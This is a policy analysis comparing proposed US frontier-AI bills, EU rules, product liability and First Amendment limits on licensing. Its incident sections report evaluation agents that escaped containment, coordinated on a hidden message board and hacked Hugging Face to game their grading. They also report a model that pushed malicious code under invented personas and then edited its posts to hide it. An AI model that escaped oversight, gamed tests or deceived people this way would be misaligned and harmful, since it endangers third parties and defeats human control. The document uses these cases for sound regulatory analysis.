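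### Licensing the inspectors

The FRONTIER Act would create a licence for the organisations that inspect developers, rather than for the developers themselves. To become an independent verification organisation, an applicant would send the under secretary a plan describing its tests and measurements, how it would prescribe repairs, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new technology. The under secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.

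If a developer's framework promises, for example, to test each model for hacking ability before release, the annual auditor checks that the company ran the test. The verifier judges whether the test was good enough, whether the company responded sensibly to the result, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The verifier can demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and its work covers internal use as well as release.

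A verifier would report at least every six months, on this timetable:

1. The verifier sends its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, listing any weaknesses and the repairs it recommends.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier what it has done or intends to do about them.
3. The verifier has seven days to give an opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
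4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the under secretary its response and the verifier's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If new evidence undermines an earlier conclusion, the verifier must submit a further report within seven days. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The under secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time.

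None of this delays a launch. A very large developer could release a model in the months between two reports, as long as it published its own report on the model by the same day. The bill also does not directly require the developer to make the repairs. The developer can face penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing access, missing a deadline or misleading officials, but it could apparently answer honestly that it disagrees with the verifier and intends to do nothing. The pressure to make the repairs would then have to come from the threat of bad publicity or an emergency order.

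Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes this model, argues that AI moves too fast for fixed rules. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he calls for a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Competition could produce better tests than a standards committee that takes three years to write one. But the developer chooses its verifier and presumably pays it. Only a handful of companies would be in the top tier, so a verifier would have reason to worry that being strict could lose it a client and a large share of its income. Boeing's authorised staff faced a similar conflict of interest over the 737 MAX.

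To counter this, the bill would require verifiers to disclose their funding and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report every year on the verifiers' independence. The under secretary would revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Losing a licence is a serious penalty, but catastrophes are rare, so a lax verifier might stay in business for years before anyone noticed. Letting the under secretary assign verifiers to developers would remove much of the temptation to be lenient.

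The bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, a single claim could bankrupt a verifier, so few organisations might enter the market. Still, a verifier that carelessly missed a fatal flaw would owe the victims nothing, so its accountability for outcomes is limited.

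### When benefits outweigh the risk

Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would judge developers against a legal definition of acceptable risk, which the EU's rules lack. A developer has done enough to reduce the risk if the model's expected benefits outweigh its remaining catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is.

Suppose a model is expected to bring society $50 billion in benefits but might help someone cause a pandemic that kills a million people. American agencies have often valued a life saved at around $13 million when assessing safety rules, which would put the harm at around $13 trillion.

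| Chance of the pandemic | Expected harm | Acceptable under the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1.3 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $13 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | $130 billion | No |

The answer changes when the probability of such an event crosses about 1 in 260. Nobody can currently estimate that probability so precisely, and two honest verifiers' estimates could differ by a factor of 100.

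The definition is also weaker than ordinary cost-benefit analysis because it compares a model's total risks with its total benefits. If the chance of harm were 1 in 10,000, a safeguard that cost $100 million and halved the risk would prevent $650 million of expected harm. An economist would recommend the safeguard, but the model already passes without it. The definition also permits more danger the more useful a model is, even though the people who profit from the model may not be the ones at risk.

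In the bill's defence, any law that allows frontier models accepts some chance of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act at least makes the comparison explicit and has an outsider do it, whereas developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice set their own limits. A verifier could also admit that the risk can't be measured precisely and ask for wide safety margins, as the early nuclear regulators did.

### Stopping a model by emergency order

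The strongest part of the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover every developer above the computing threshold, however small, and would apply from the day the bill became law.

Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The secretary should normally have warned the developer and given it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step if there is no time. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the secretary has to show the developer the evidence and prove that it is adequate. The provisional order expires on 15 April at the latest. To keep the model off the market, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings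 by then. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times, but needs a new finding each time.

A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which may overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Before that, courts can hear only constitutional objections. A secretary could therefore halt a model for 45 days, let the order lapse and never have to defend the evidence before a judge. The government could not repeat this on the same facts, but 45 days is more than twice as long as the June controls on Anthropic's models lasted. In this industry, a company could lose its lead in that time.

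Breaking an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and a deliberate breach could bring up to ten years in prison. An order also covers new versions of the model, including any that the developer later trains on the halted model's answers.

The reach of the secretary's emergency power depends on the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, whereas in ordinary speech an imminent danger is one that is about to happen. A catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material. If a model on sale today could give real help to someone making a pathogen, the risk is arguably present, even if nobody is known to be planning an attack. On this reading, the secretary could halt almost any model with a serious dangerous ability and weak safeguards. The text would also support a developer who replied that Congress must have meant to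 limit the power by calling it an emergency one.

In return, the bill would bar federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. This limit seems aimed at improvised measures such as the export-control letter to Anthropic. Officials might get around it by giving a different reason, for example that foreign armies could use the model.

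### What Trahan's version changes

Trahan later revised the FRONTIER Act. The July text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers on disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in force, according to Hashim and colleagues. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan is still talking to him.

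The revision still relies on private verifiers. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version came a little closer to setting such standards by directing the under secretary to issue minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. A bold official might have used those requirements to limit risk, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office described this rule-making authority as "narrow", so the sponsors probably did not intend that. The July text also left developers to identify the risk thresholds in their own frameworks.

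### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December as part of what his press release (distributed by Targeted News Service) called a major AI safety package. Hashim and colleagues describe only this bill, of the three, as a full licensing regime. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the testing. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies and called for a law to require it in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

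The verifier would have a different role under the MONITOR Act than under the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act lets a company release a model while its verifier still has concerns, and the commerce secretary has to make a case for stopping it. The MONITOR Act bars release until the government is satisfied, so a developer with inconclusive test results would have to wait, where the FRONTIER Act would let it go ahead.

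Hashim and colleagues do not report which models would need approval, what evidence would suffice, how long officials could take or where a developer could appeal. Depending on these details, a licence could be a formality or a severe restriction. Much would depend on what happens if officials do not respond, as it did for American drugs before and after 1962. Automatic approval after a short deadline would favour developers, while a licence with no deadline could keep a model off the market until it was obsolete.

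The kind of evidence a regulator requires also matters. It could require a passing score on a fixed set of tests, which is quick to check but easy to prepare for. Or it could require a safety case, which might cover dangers the tests miss but would need officials expert enough to find its flaws. The law would also have to specify which updates count as a new release.

Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Their view fits the handling of GPT-5.6, but the administration denies that companies need permission, and a statute would settle whether they do.

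Approval at release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

### Government testers inside the company

The SAFE AI Act would start earlier. Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Don Beyer (D-Virginia) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office, Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies.

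Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before employees used them as well as before the public did. The nearest precedent is the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. An evaluator on site could notice that a model was behaving oddly in training, or that engineers had switched off a monitor, long before either appeared in a quarterly report. The government would also not have to rely on a private verifier that needed the developer's business. But it would have to hire people whom AI companies can pay far more, and long postings can make inspectors too friendly with the people they inspect.

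Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute had asked the Senate for something similar. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition called for the government to set binding standards, for independent evaluators to examine models before internal and external use, and for states to keep the right to go further. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the SAFE AI Act meets all three demands. The FRONTIER Act falls short on the first, and even its continuous assessments don't have to happen before a model is first used.

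Under the most unusual provision, CAISI, the federal body that tests frontier models, could require a company to specify and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. The fear is that such systems would improve faster than people could check them.

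A limit on inputs would be easier to enforce than a limit on capabilities. For example, a developer might agree to increase its training compute no more than threefold a year, while the largest runs have been growing about fivefold. Inspectors could check this, but better training methods would let the company's models improve faster than the added compute alone would allow. A limit on capabilities addresses the danger directly, but it needs an agreed scale, and a model that improves slowly on average can still suddenly become good at one dangerous task. A company might also discover only after training that it had exceeded the limit. ControlAI's outright ban on AI that develops other AI would avoid these measurement problems.

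The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would suit the Hugging Face case better than product liability does, because Hugging Face had bought nothing from OpenAI, the agents were not on the market, and nobody had told them to attack. If the final wording is as broad as that summary, Hugging Face might not need to prove a defect.

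A hospital attacked by a criminal who used a model would have a weaker claim, because the model did what its user intended. A court would have to decide whether "unintended" refers to the developer's intentions or the user's.

Hashim and colleagues say the draft's biggest problem is how slowly it would take effect. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only 18 months after the bill passed. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, most duties would apply from July 2028, after developers had released several more generations of models.

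The delay would give the regulator time to recruit evaluators and write standards, and the EU postponed its own high-risk rules for similar reasons. The FRONTIER Act is not much faster. Its July version gives the under secretary 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and the largest developers must hire a verifier within a year after the first suitable one gets its licence. If the under secretary used the full 180 days, that deadline would also fall about 18 months after enactment at the earliest, and later if the first applicants were slow to qualify.

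### The bills side by side

| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above 10^26 operations; heavier duties depend on revenue and spending | An advanced model (threshold not reported) | A frontier model (threshold not reported) |
| Stage | Regular assessment of the company, including internal use; public report by launch | Before release | Before internal use and before release |
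| Who decides whether a model goes ahead | The developer, unless the commerce secretary steps in | The government, after private verifiers have tested the model | The government, after its own evaluators have tested the model |
| Burden of proof | The secretary must justify stopping a model | The developer must obtain approval | The model must meet government standards |
| Power to stop a model | Provisional order of up to 45 days, then renewable orders of up to 90 days | Refusal of approval | Blocking of release, and emergency orders |
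| Start | Emergency power at once; verifiers after roughly 18 months or more | Not reported | Emergency power almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |

Suppose a company with $8 billion in revenue and $15 billion in AI spending has just trained a model that is alarmingly good at hacking. Under the FRONTIER Act, its engineers could use the model immediately, and the company could sell it the following week if it published a report and received no emergency order. The MONITOR Act would make the company wait before selling the model. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would have to test the model before the company's own engineers could use it.

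### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of deaths, injuries or damage above SB 53's thresholds, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Next Web reported that officials would have to prove this to a court.

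Outside evaluators would assess developers periodically. They would have to register with the Commerce Department but, unlike verifiers under the FRONTIER Act, would not need a licence. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report the risk to the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

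The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary stop a model first and defend the decision later, while under Anthropic's draft the model would stay in use until a judge agreed to block it. This need not take long, because American courts can issue temporary orders within days, sometimes within hours. A judge would also be a check on officials who wanted to punish a company for political reasons, which Anthropic has grounds for wanting after the letter it received in June.

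But the government would have to prove that a model poses an imminent danger, when the developer understands the model far better. That may be possible once agents are attacking someone's computers, but it would be much harder before release, when the evidence might consist of a few worrying test results. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. A milder version of the second criticism could also be made of the July FRONTIER Act, which would close off other federal powers too but give the secretary a faster one in exchange.

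Anthropic confirmed the draft and told Politico that its policies were sensible and that Congress should act on them. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump White House on AI, criticized the draft from the opposite direction. He objected that it treats any model above 10^25 FLOP as frontier and would eventually burden much smaller companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. If the estimate Rahman cites is right, GPT-5 falls between the two, so Anthropic's draft would cover it, but the commerce secretary could not use the FRONTIER Act's emergency power against it.

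## Which catastrophes each approach would catch

Twice in July 2026, AI agents attacked outsiders during testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model tried to slip malicious code into public software during a British government test. Both are hard cases for product law because neither attack came from a product doing a job for a customer, and they aren't easy cases for licensing either.

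### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July OpenAI resumed a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to break into a practice target through one particular flaw, which was impossible for roughly a third of the targets. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Two of the three investigators work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. They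 had assumed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify cheats. No such grader existed, so they could have submitted the answers they had already worked out.

The investigators had six days on site and too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that the model made mistakes and that they may not have caught them all.

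According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. Such tampering would have endangered everyone who downloads them. Neither company described any deaths, or damage near the $1 billion threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, so the attack was a near miss by those definitions.

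OpenAI had several chances to prevent it:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the evaluation and advised that they did not need to stop the run.
- **5 July:** Staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software store. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing two days later.
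- **11 to 13 July:** The agents attacked Hugging Face, which locked them out.
- **19 July:** OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. It connected the two the next day.

A regulator who had heard about the first episode would have had six weeks to act. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has lost control of a frontier model. But the bill does not define loss of control, and a reporting duty works only if the engineers who see something odd recognize it as reportable. OpenAI writes that even in early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp the significance of the message board.

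The commerce secretary would also have needed to find an "imminent catastrophic risk" before stopping the model. In May there was little evidence of one, since some of the first agents to misuse the software store were only looking for missing files. A government evaluator with the power to pause a test for poor containment would have been more useful than an emergency power reserved for catastrophes. TNW's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI found training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, so an inspector would have had reason to look at training too.

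In Europe, the legal argument depends on which model did the damage. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI (2026) never intended to release and has since deactivated. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the European policy think tank cep, concludes that there is therefore no clear duty to report the incident, because the AI Act's incident rules apply to models on the market. But the other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been publicly available since 9 July. One Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face production server, and others copied data from private datasets. These actions give the European Commission a firmer basis for a case than the research model's do, although OpenAI could reply that it had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have.

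Developers can report an incident even when it is unclear whether the law requires them to. OpenAI did this when it filed an EU report about agents that had taken over a German wiki, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Filing is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

### When the tester is the government

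Twelve days after Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents, a model began attacking people during a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government. AISI had set seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks. It gave them internet access and left the developers' cyber safeguards off to measure what the models could do for a capable attacker.

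AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

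The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the first alert, but that alert came from general network monitoring, because nobody was watching the test live. The best time to act was before the test began. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider.

Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited customers for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, though not in the configuration that AISI tested.

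Testing frontier models is itself dangerous, which is a problem for proposals to have officials or licensed inspectors test every one. Anthropic found four similar incidents in its own evaluations, all in tests built by one outside partner that had mistakenly connected the models to the internet. The FRONTIER Act does not count giving a model to an evaluator as deployment, so a developer could do so without first publishing a report. The bill also does not require an organisation applying to become a verification organisation to explain how it would contain the model. The under secretary could add that requirement by regulation, and probably should.

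### One model under seven regimes

A hypothetical model makes the regimes easier to compare. It is a general assistant that happens to be very good at hacking. An American company with an office in Dublin trains it with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Over the past three years, the company has earned $6 billion and spent $12 billion on AI. Its staff use the model for four months before the company sells access in America and Europe. The company later publishes the weights.

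The table assumes that the EU's postponed rules have taken effect and that Congress has passed each bill. It uses ControlAI's plan for the training licence.

| | Four months of internal use | Sale as a service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | No duties, unless staff in the EU use the model for a listed purpose such as hiring | No duties for the general assistant. A customer who turns it into a hiring tool must check the tool, and the authorities can withdraw it | As for sale |
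| EU model rules | Told: the Commission, once the company knows training will pass 10^25 FLOP. Tests: the company. Can stop it: disputed | Told: the AI Office, by launch. Tests: the company, often with outside evaluators; the Commission may test too. Can stop it: the Commission | As for sale, but a recall cannot reach the copies |
| Product liability | Told: nobody. Tests: nobody has to. A court may award damages after harm, but probably not under the EU directive | Told: nobody. Tests: nobody has to. A court can award damages after harm | As for sale, but the EU directive may not cover weights given away free |
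| Training licence | Told: the regulator, before training. Tests: the company, under its risk plan. Can stop it: the regulator | Told: the regulator, through application licences. Can stop it: the regulator | Anyone building on the weights needs a licence, but the regulator cannot find every copy |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Told: the under secretary, usually every three months and after incidents. Tests: the company, with a private verifier reporting at least every six months. Can stop it: the commerce secretary, in an emergency | The same, and the public gets a report by launch | A new public report by release. The secretary can stop the release but not recall the copies |
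| MONITOR Act | No duties reported | Tests: private verifiers. Can stop it: the government, by refusing approval | Not reported whether this needs a new approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Tests: government evaluators, before staff use it. Can stop it: the commerce secretary | The same, before the public uses it | Not reported; a block would have to come before publication |

The EU's high-risk rules can apply to internal use, because a company's own first use of a system in the EU counts as putting it into service. If the Dublin office adapted the model to rank its own job applicants, the company would have to meet the high-risk requirements. Those requirements would not apply to engineers in the same office using the model to look for security flaws.

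According to Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, it is an open question whether the rest of the AI Act applies during those four months. Pistillo examines whether the Act could cover an internal system because the provider puts it into service in the EU, because the company using it is based there, or because someone uses its output there. However, the Act has exclusions for research and testing. One covers only models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. It fits the invented model badly, because the company always meant to sell it, but fits OpenAI's research model much better. The exclusion therefore favours a model that its developer never plans to sell, however dangerous the model is.

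Keeping a model in-house for four months is not unusual. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the invented model could go from first use to public sale between two of the verifier's reports. The verifier would have continuing access and could report more often if it thought the risk required it. But the only routine report officials could count on in those months would be a summary written by the company.

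Once a company publishes a model's weights, no one can stop the model. The FRONTIER Act treats publication as a "substantial modification" that requires a new public report, even if the company has sold the same model for a year. A bill from July, described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies, but a company can't shut down copies on other people's computers.

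Liability may even weaken once a company releases a model's weights for free. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The company could argue that free weights qualify for this exemption, and a victim could answer that a business with billions in revenue gives models away to attract paying customers. If the company won, releasing the weights would have ended both its control over the model and its liability under the directive.

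### Gaps that neither approach closes

Nearly every leading AI developer is based outside the EU. According to IAPP, Anthropic declined in spring 2026 to meet members of the European Parliament and cybersecurity officials about Mythos, because the invitation came at short notice. The AI Act now gives the Commission more leverage, because a developer that wants European customers has to answer its questions. But keeping a model off the European market does not stop a criminal elsewhere from using it against a European hospital.

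American laws would have similar limits. The FRONTIER Act covers any developer operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", so a Chinese company with American customers would have to file reports, but an American inspector could not enter its laboratory. A training licence is even weaker, since a developer can train in a country that does not require one.

The best open-weight models, mostly Chinese, are months behind the leading closed models. If the gap were six months, a regime that kept every dangerous closed model from the public would delay the danger by only about six months. The delay could be valuable against hacking, because software companies could use the time to find and repair flaws. It would achieve much less against a pathogen made with a model's help, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer.

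The FRONTIER Act exempts public information only if it is available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, so a company could not defend a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's free model gives the same one. Product law also applies to some uses of open models, because a business that builds one into a medical device or a machine still has to make the result safe.

Neither licensing nor incident-reporting rules would constrain someone who steals a model. A training licence can require a company to prove its security before there is a model to steal, whereas the Commission might not check security until the model is on sale. After a theft, either approach can do little beyond requiring a prompt report, and people harmed by the stolen model might get no compensation under the EU's liability directive if the company had not yet released it.

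Most of these laws deliberately exclude military use. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. Licensing has the same gap in other industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, does not license the US Navy's reactors. The reasons for these exclusions include secrecy and the chain of command. But if an army's AI agents escaped during a test, as OpenAI's did, the civilian regulator might have no role.

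Models below the compute threshold are a growing problem. If the compute needed for a given level of performance kept halving every 8.4 months, another developer could match the invented model with less than 10^26 FLOP after about 13 months. The new model would be just as good at hacking, but the FRONTIER Act, including its emergency power, would not apply to it. The compute needed would take about three and a half years to fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25, and the Commission could still designate a model below that threshold individually. The EU's high-risk rules and product liability have no compute threshold, so they would apply as before.

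### The harm that a few large firms don't cause

Product law also covers far more of the harm that people actually suffer. A biased hiring tool, a faulty medical device or a chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself can run on a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Character.AI was never among the leading developers, yet its chatbots were the subject of one of the first important court rulings on AI as a product.

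The American definitions of catastrophic risk would exclude even very large harm if it were spread across many incidents. If an assistant with 200 million users gave bad medical advice that contributed to one death a year for every million users, it would contribute to 200 deaths a year. That is four times the threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, but both laws count only deaths from a single incident, and these deaths would be separate incidents. Each family could bring a product liability claim, and a regulator of medical devices could act if the company marketed the assistant for diagnosis.

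Supporters of the FRONTIER Act see its narrow scope as a strength. One, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, praises it for focusing only on the handful of companies at the frontier. This focus makes sense for new and dangerous abilities, which usually appear first in the most expensive models. The bill would also keep the rules on ordinary harm. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the July text preserved generally applicable laws, state rules on how businesses use AI, and laws protecting minors. A government can have both kinds of law, but a licence for frontier developers alone would not change how the hiring tool and the chatbot are regulated.

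A licensing regime limited to a few firms would also miss some catastrophes. For example, a small company might sell a modest model that helps run a regional power grid, and an error in it could cut power to hospitals. The company would not need a frontier licence. The EU's high-risk rules would apply because they cover critical infrastructure regardless of model size, but they would let the company certify the system itself.

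## Legal certainty and the capacity to regulate

A law that covers the right models can still fail if developers cannot work out what it requires, a court strikes it down, or the regulator lacks the staff to enforce it.

### Does the law apply?

A developer planning a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP knows that the EU will presume its model poses systemic risk, and that the FRONTIER Act would not apply. Disputes over how to count failed runs or synthetic data matter only to developers close to a threshold. Designation by the European Commission is harder to foresee, but it ends in a formal decision that the developer can challenge.

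Product law is usually just as clear, provided everyone agrees that the thing is a product. The EU settled this for software by defining it as a product in the new liability directive. American developers have little more than a preliminary ruling about Character.AI, which other judges need not follow. The Trump administration's secret review framework provides the least certainty, since a start-up cannot read the definition of the models it covers.

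A developer may also know that one law applies without knowing which others still do. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) examined the Great American AI Act, the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. No existing pre-emption statute uses that phrase, so no court has interpreted it. The draft defined development to include deciding before release whether a model was safe enough. A court might therefore have struck down a state law requiring companies to test children's chatbots before launch, or upheld it as a rule about products for children.

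### How much safety is enough?

In 2010 a Boston jury awarded $1.5 million to Carlos Osorio, who had badly injured his hand on a table saw of a common design. An inventor had developed a device that stops the blade when it touches skin, and Osorio argued that a saw without such protection was defective. An appeals court upheld the verdict the next year. The manufacturer could predict from decades of case law that the two sides would argue over the cost and practicality of a safer design. But even for a product as familiar as the table saw, it could not predict from those cases that it would lose over a design much like its competitors'.

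A developer whose model had helped someone attack a hospital would know the procedure just as well but have even less idea of the likely result, because no court has decided which safeguards a reasonably designed frontier model needs.

A new statute can name the hazard and so avoid part of that argument, but nobody has litigated its terms. For example, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation, makes its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability depend on "severe" risks or harms but never defines them. Khan (2026) points this out in a critique with the same title and compares the blueprint with a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

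Legislators can avoid such arguments by asking for very little. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and Bullock reports that xAI complies with a cursory one. California has no realistic way to demand more. xAI has ample legal certainty, but the public learns little about how the company controls its models.

### Is a licence a restraint on speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. Requiring a licence to release a model could be a prior restraint. Mark and Scher examined how such a requirement would fare in court, starting with which parts of a model are speech.

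Mark and Scher's main precedent is a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The courts protected the source code, which programmers read and discuss, but the appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, which only instructs a machine. Mark and Scher think training algorithms resemble source code and model weights resemble object code, since nobody expresses an idea by sending someone trillions of numbers. But the ruling does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

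An opponent of licensing could reply that producing language is the whole purpose of a language model. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people create with one, much as they protect other means of expression. The Supreme Court has also protected the right of American readers to receive even foreign propaganda. A company that could not get a licence might therefore argue that the government was silencing its users.

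The government could still win. If a rule does not depend on the content of speech, courts ask only whether it is substantially related to an important public interest. A requirement to protect the weights from theft should pass easily. Requiring the model to refuse to explain how to grow a pathogen probably depends on content, so the government would need a compelling interest and a rule that restricted little more speech than necessary.

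Few laws survive that test, but in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping designated terrorist groups, even by teaching them to resolve disputes peacefully. The government did not have to show that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think the government could defend rules against AI-assisted biological weapons in a similar way, but that some judges might find loss of control too abstract. They wrote this in September 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which government lawyers can now cite as a real case.

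A licence that restricts protected speech also needs procedural safeguards. Mark and Scher list clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The burden of proof is the most awkward for supporters of licensing, because an AI regulator whose tests were inconclusive might have to let the model go on sale. The licence would then work more like the FRONTIER Act's emergency power than like drug approval.

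Courts don't require all these safeguards for content-neutral rules. Legislators who want the developer to bear the burden of proof therefore have good reason to tie the licence to what a model does, such as breaking into computers or copying itself, rather than to what it writes.

Product liability raises some of the same questions, as Character.AI's defence showed. But damages are a remedy after publication, not a bar to it, so claimants avoid the particular suspicion with which courts treat prior restraints.

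### How much Congress can delegate

In 2022 the Supreme Court held that federal agencies need clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political significance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that licensing AI is such a question, and they conclude that no existing agency could license it. CAISI's parent body can write voluntary standards but cannot punish anyone for ignoring them. President Biden based his reporting rule for large training runs on a law meant to secure supplies for national defence. That was a doubtful legal basis, although nobody had challenged the order in court before President Trump revoked it.

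This makes it risky for an agency to adapt an old statute to frontier AI on its own initiative. A new statute with explicit powers or an amendment to an old one would be safer. Judges who extend product liability don't have this problem, because American courts developed most of that law themselves.

Since 2024, judges have also interpreted ambiguous statutes without deferring to the agencies that enforce them. The commerce secretary's reading of "imminent catastrophic risk" in the FRONTIER Act would therefore not be final, and a developer could ask a court to read the phrase more narrowly.

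Congress must also give an agency some principle to follow when delegating power to it. This requirement is modest, and the Supreme Court rejected a challenge based on it in a 2025 case about telephone subsidies. The Court also accepted that a private organisation could help run the programme, because a federal agency kept final authority. The use of private verifiers should therefore survive a similar challenge as long as officials make the binding decisions.

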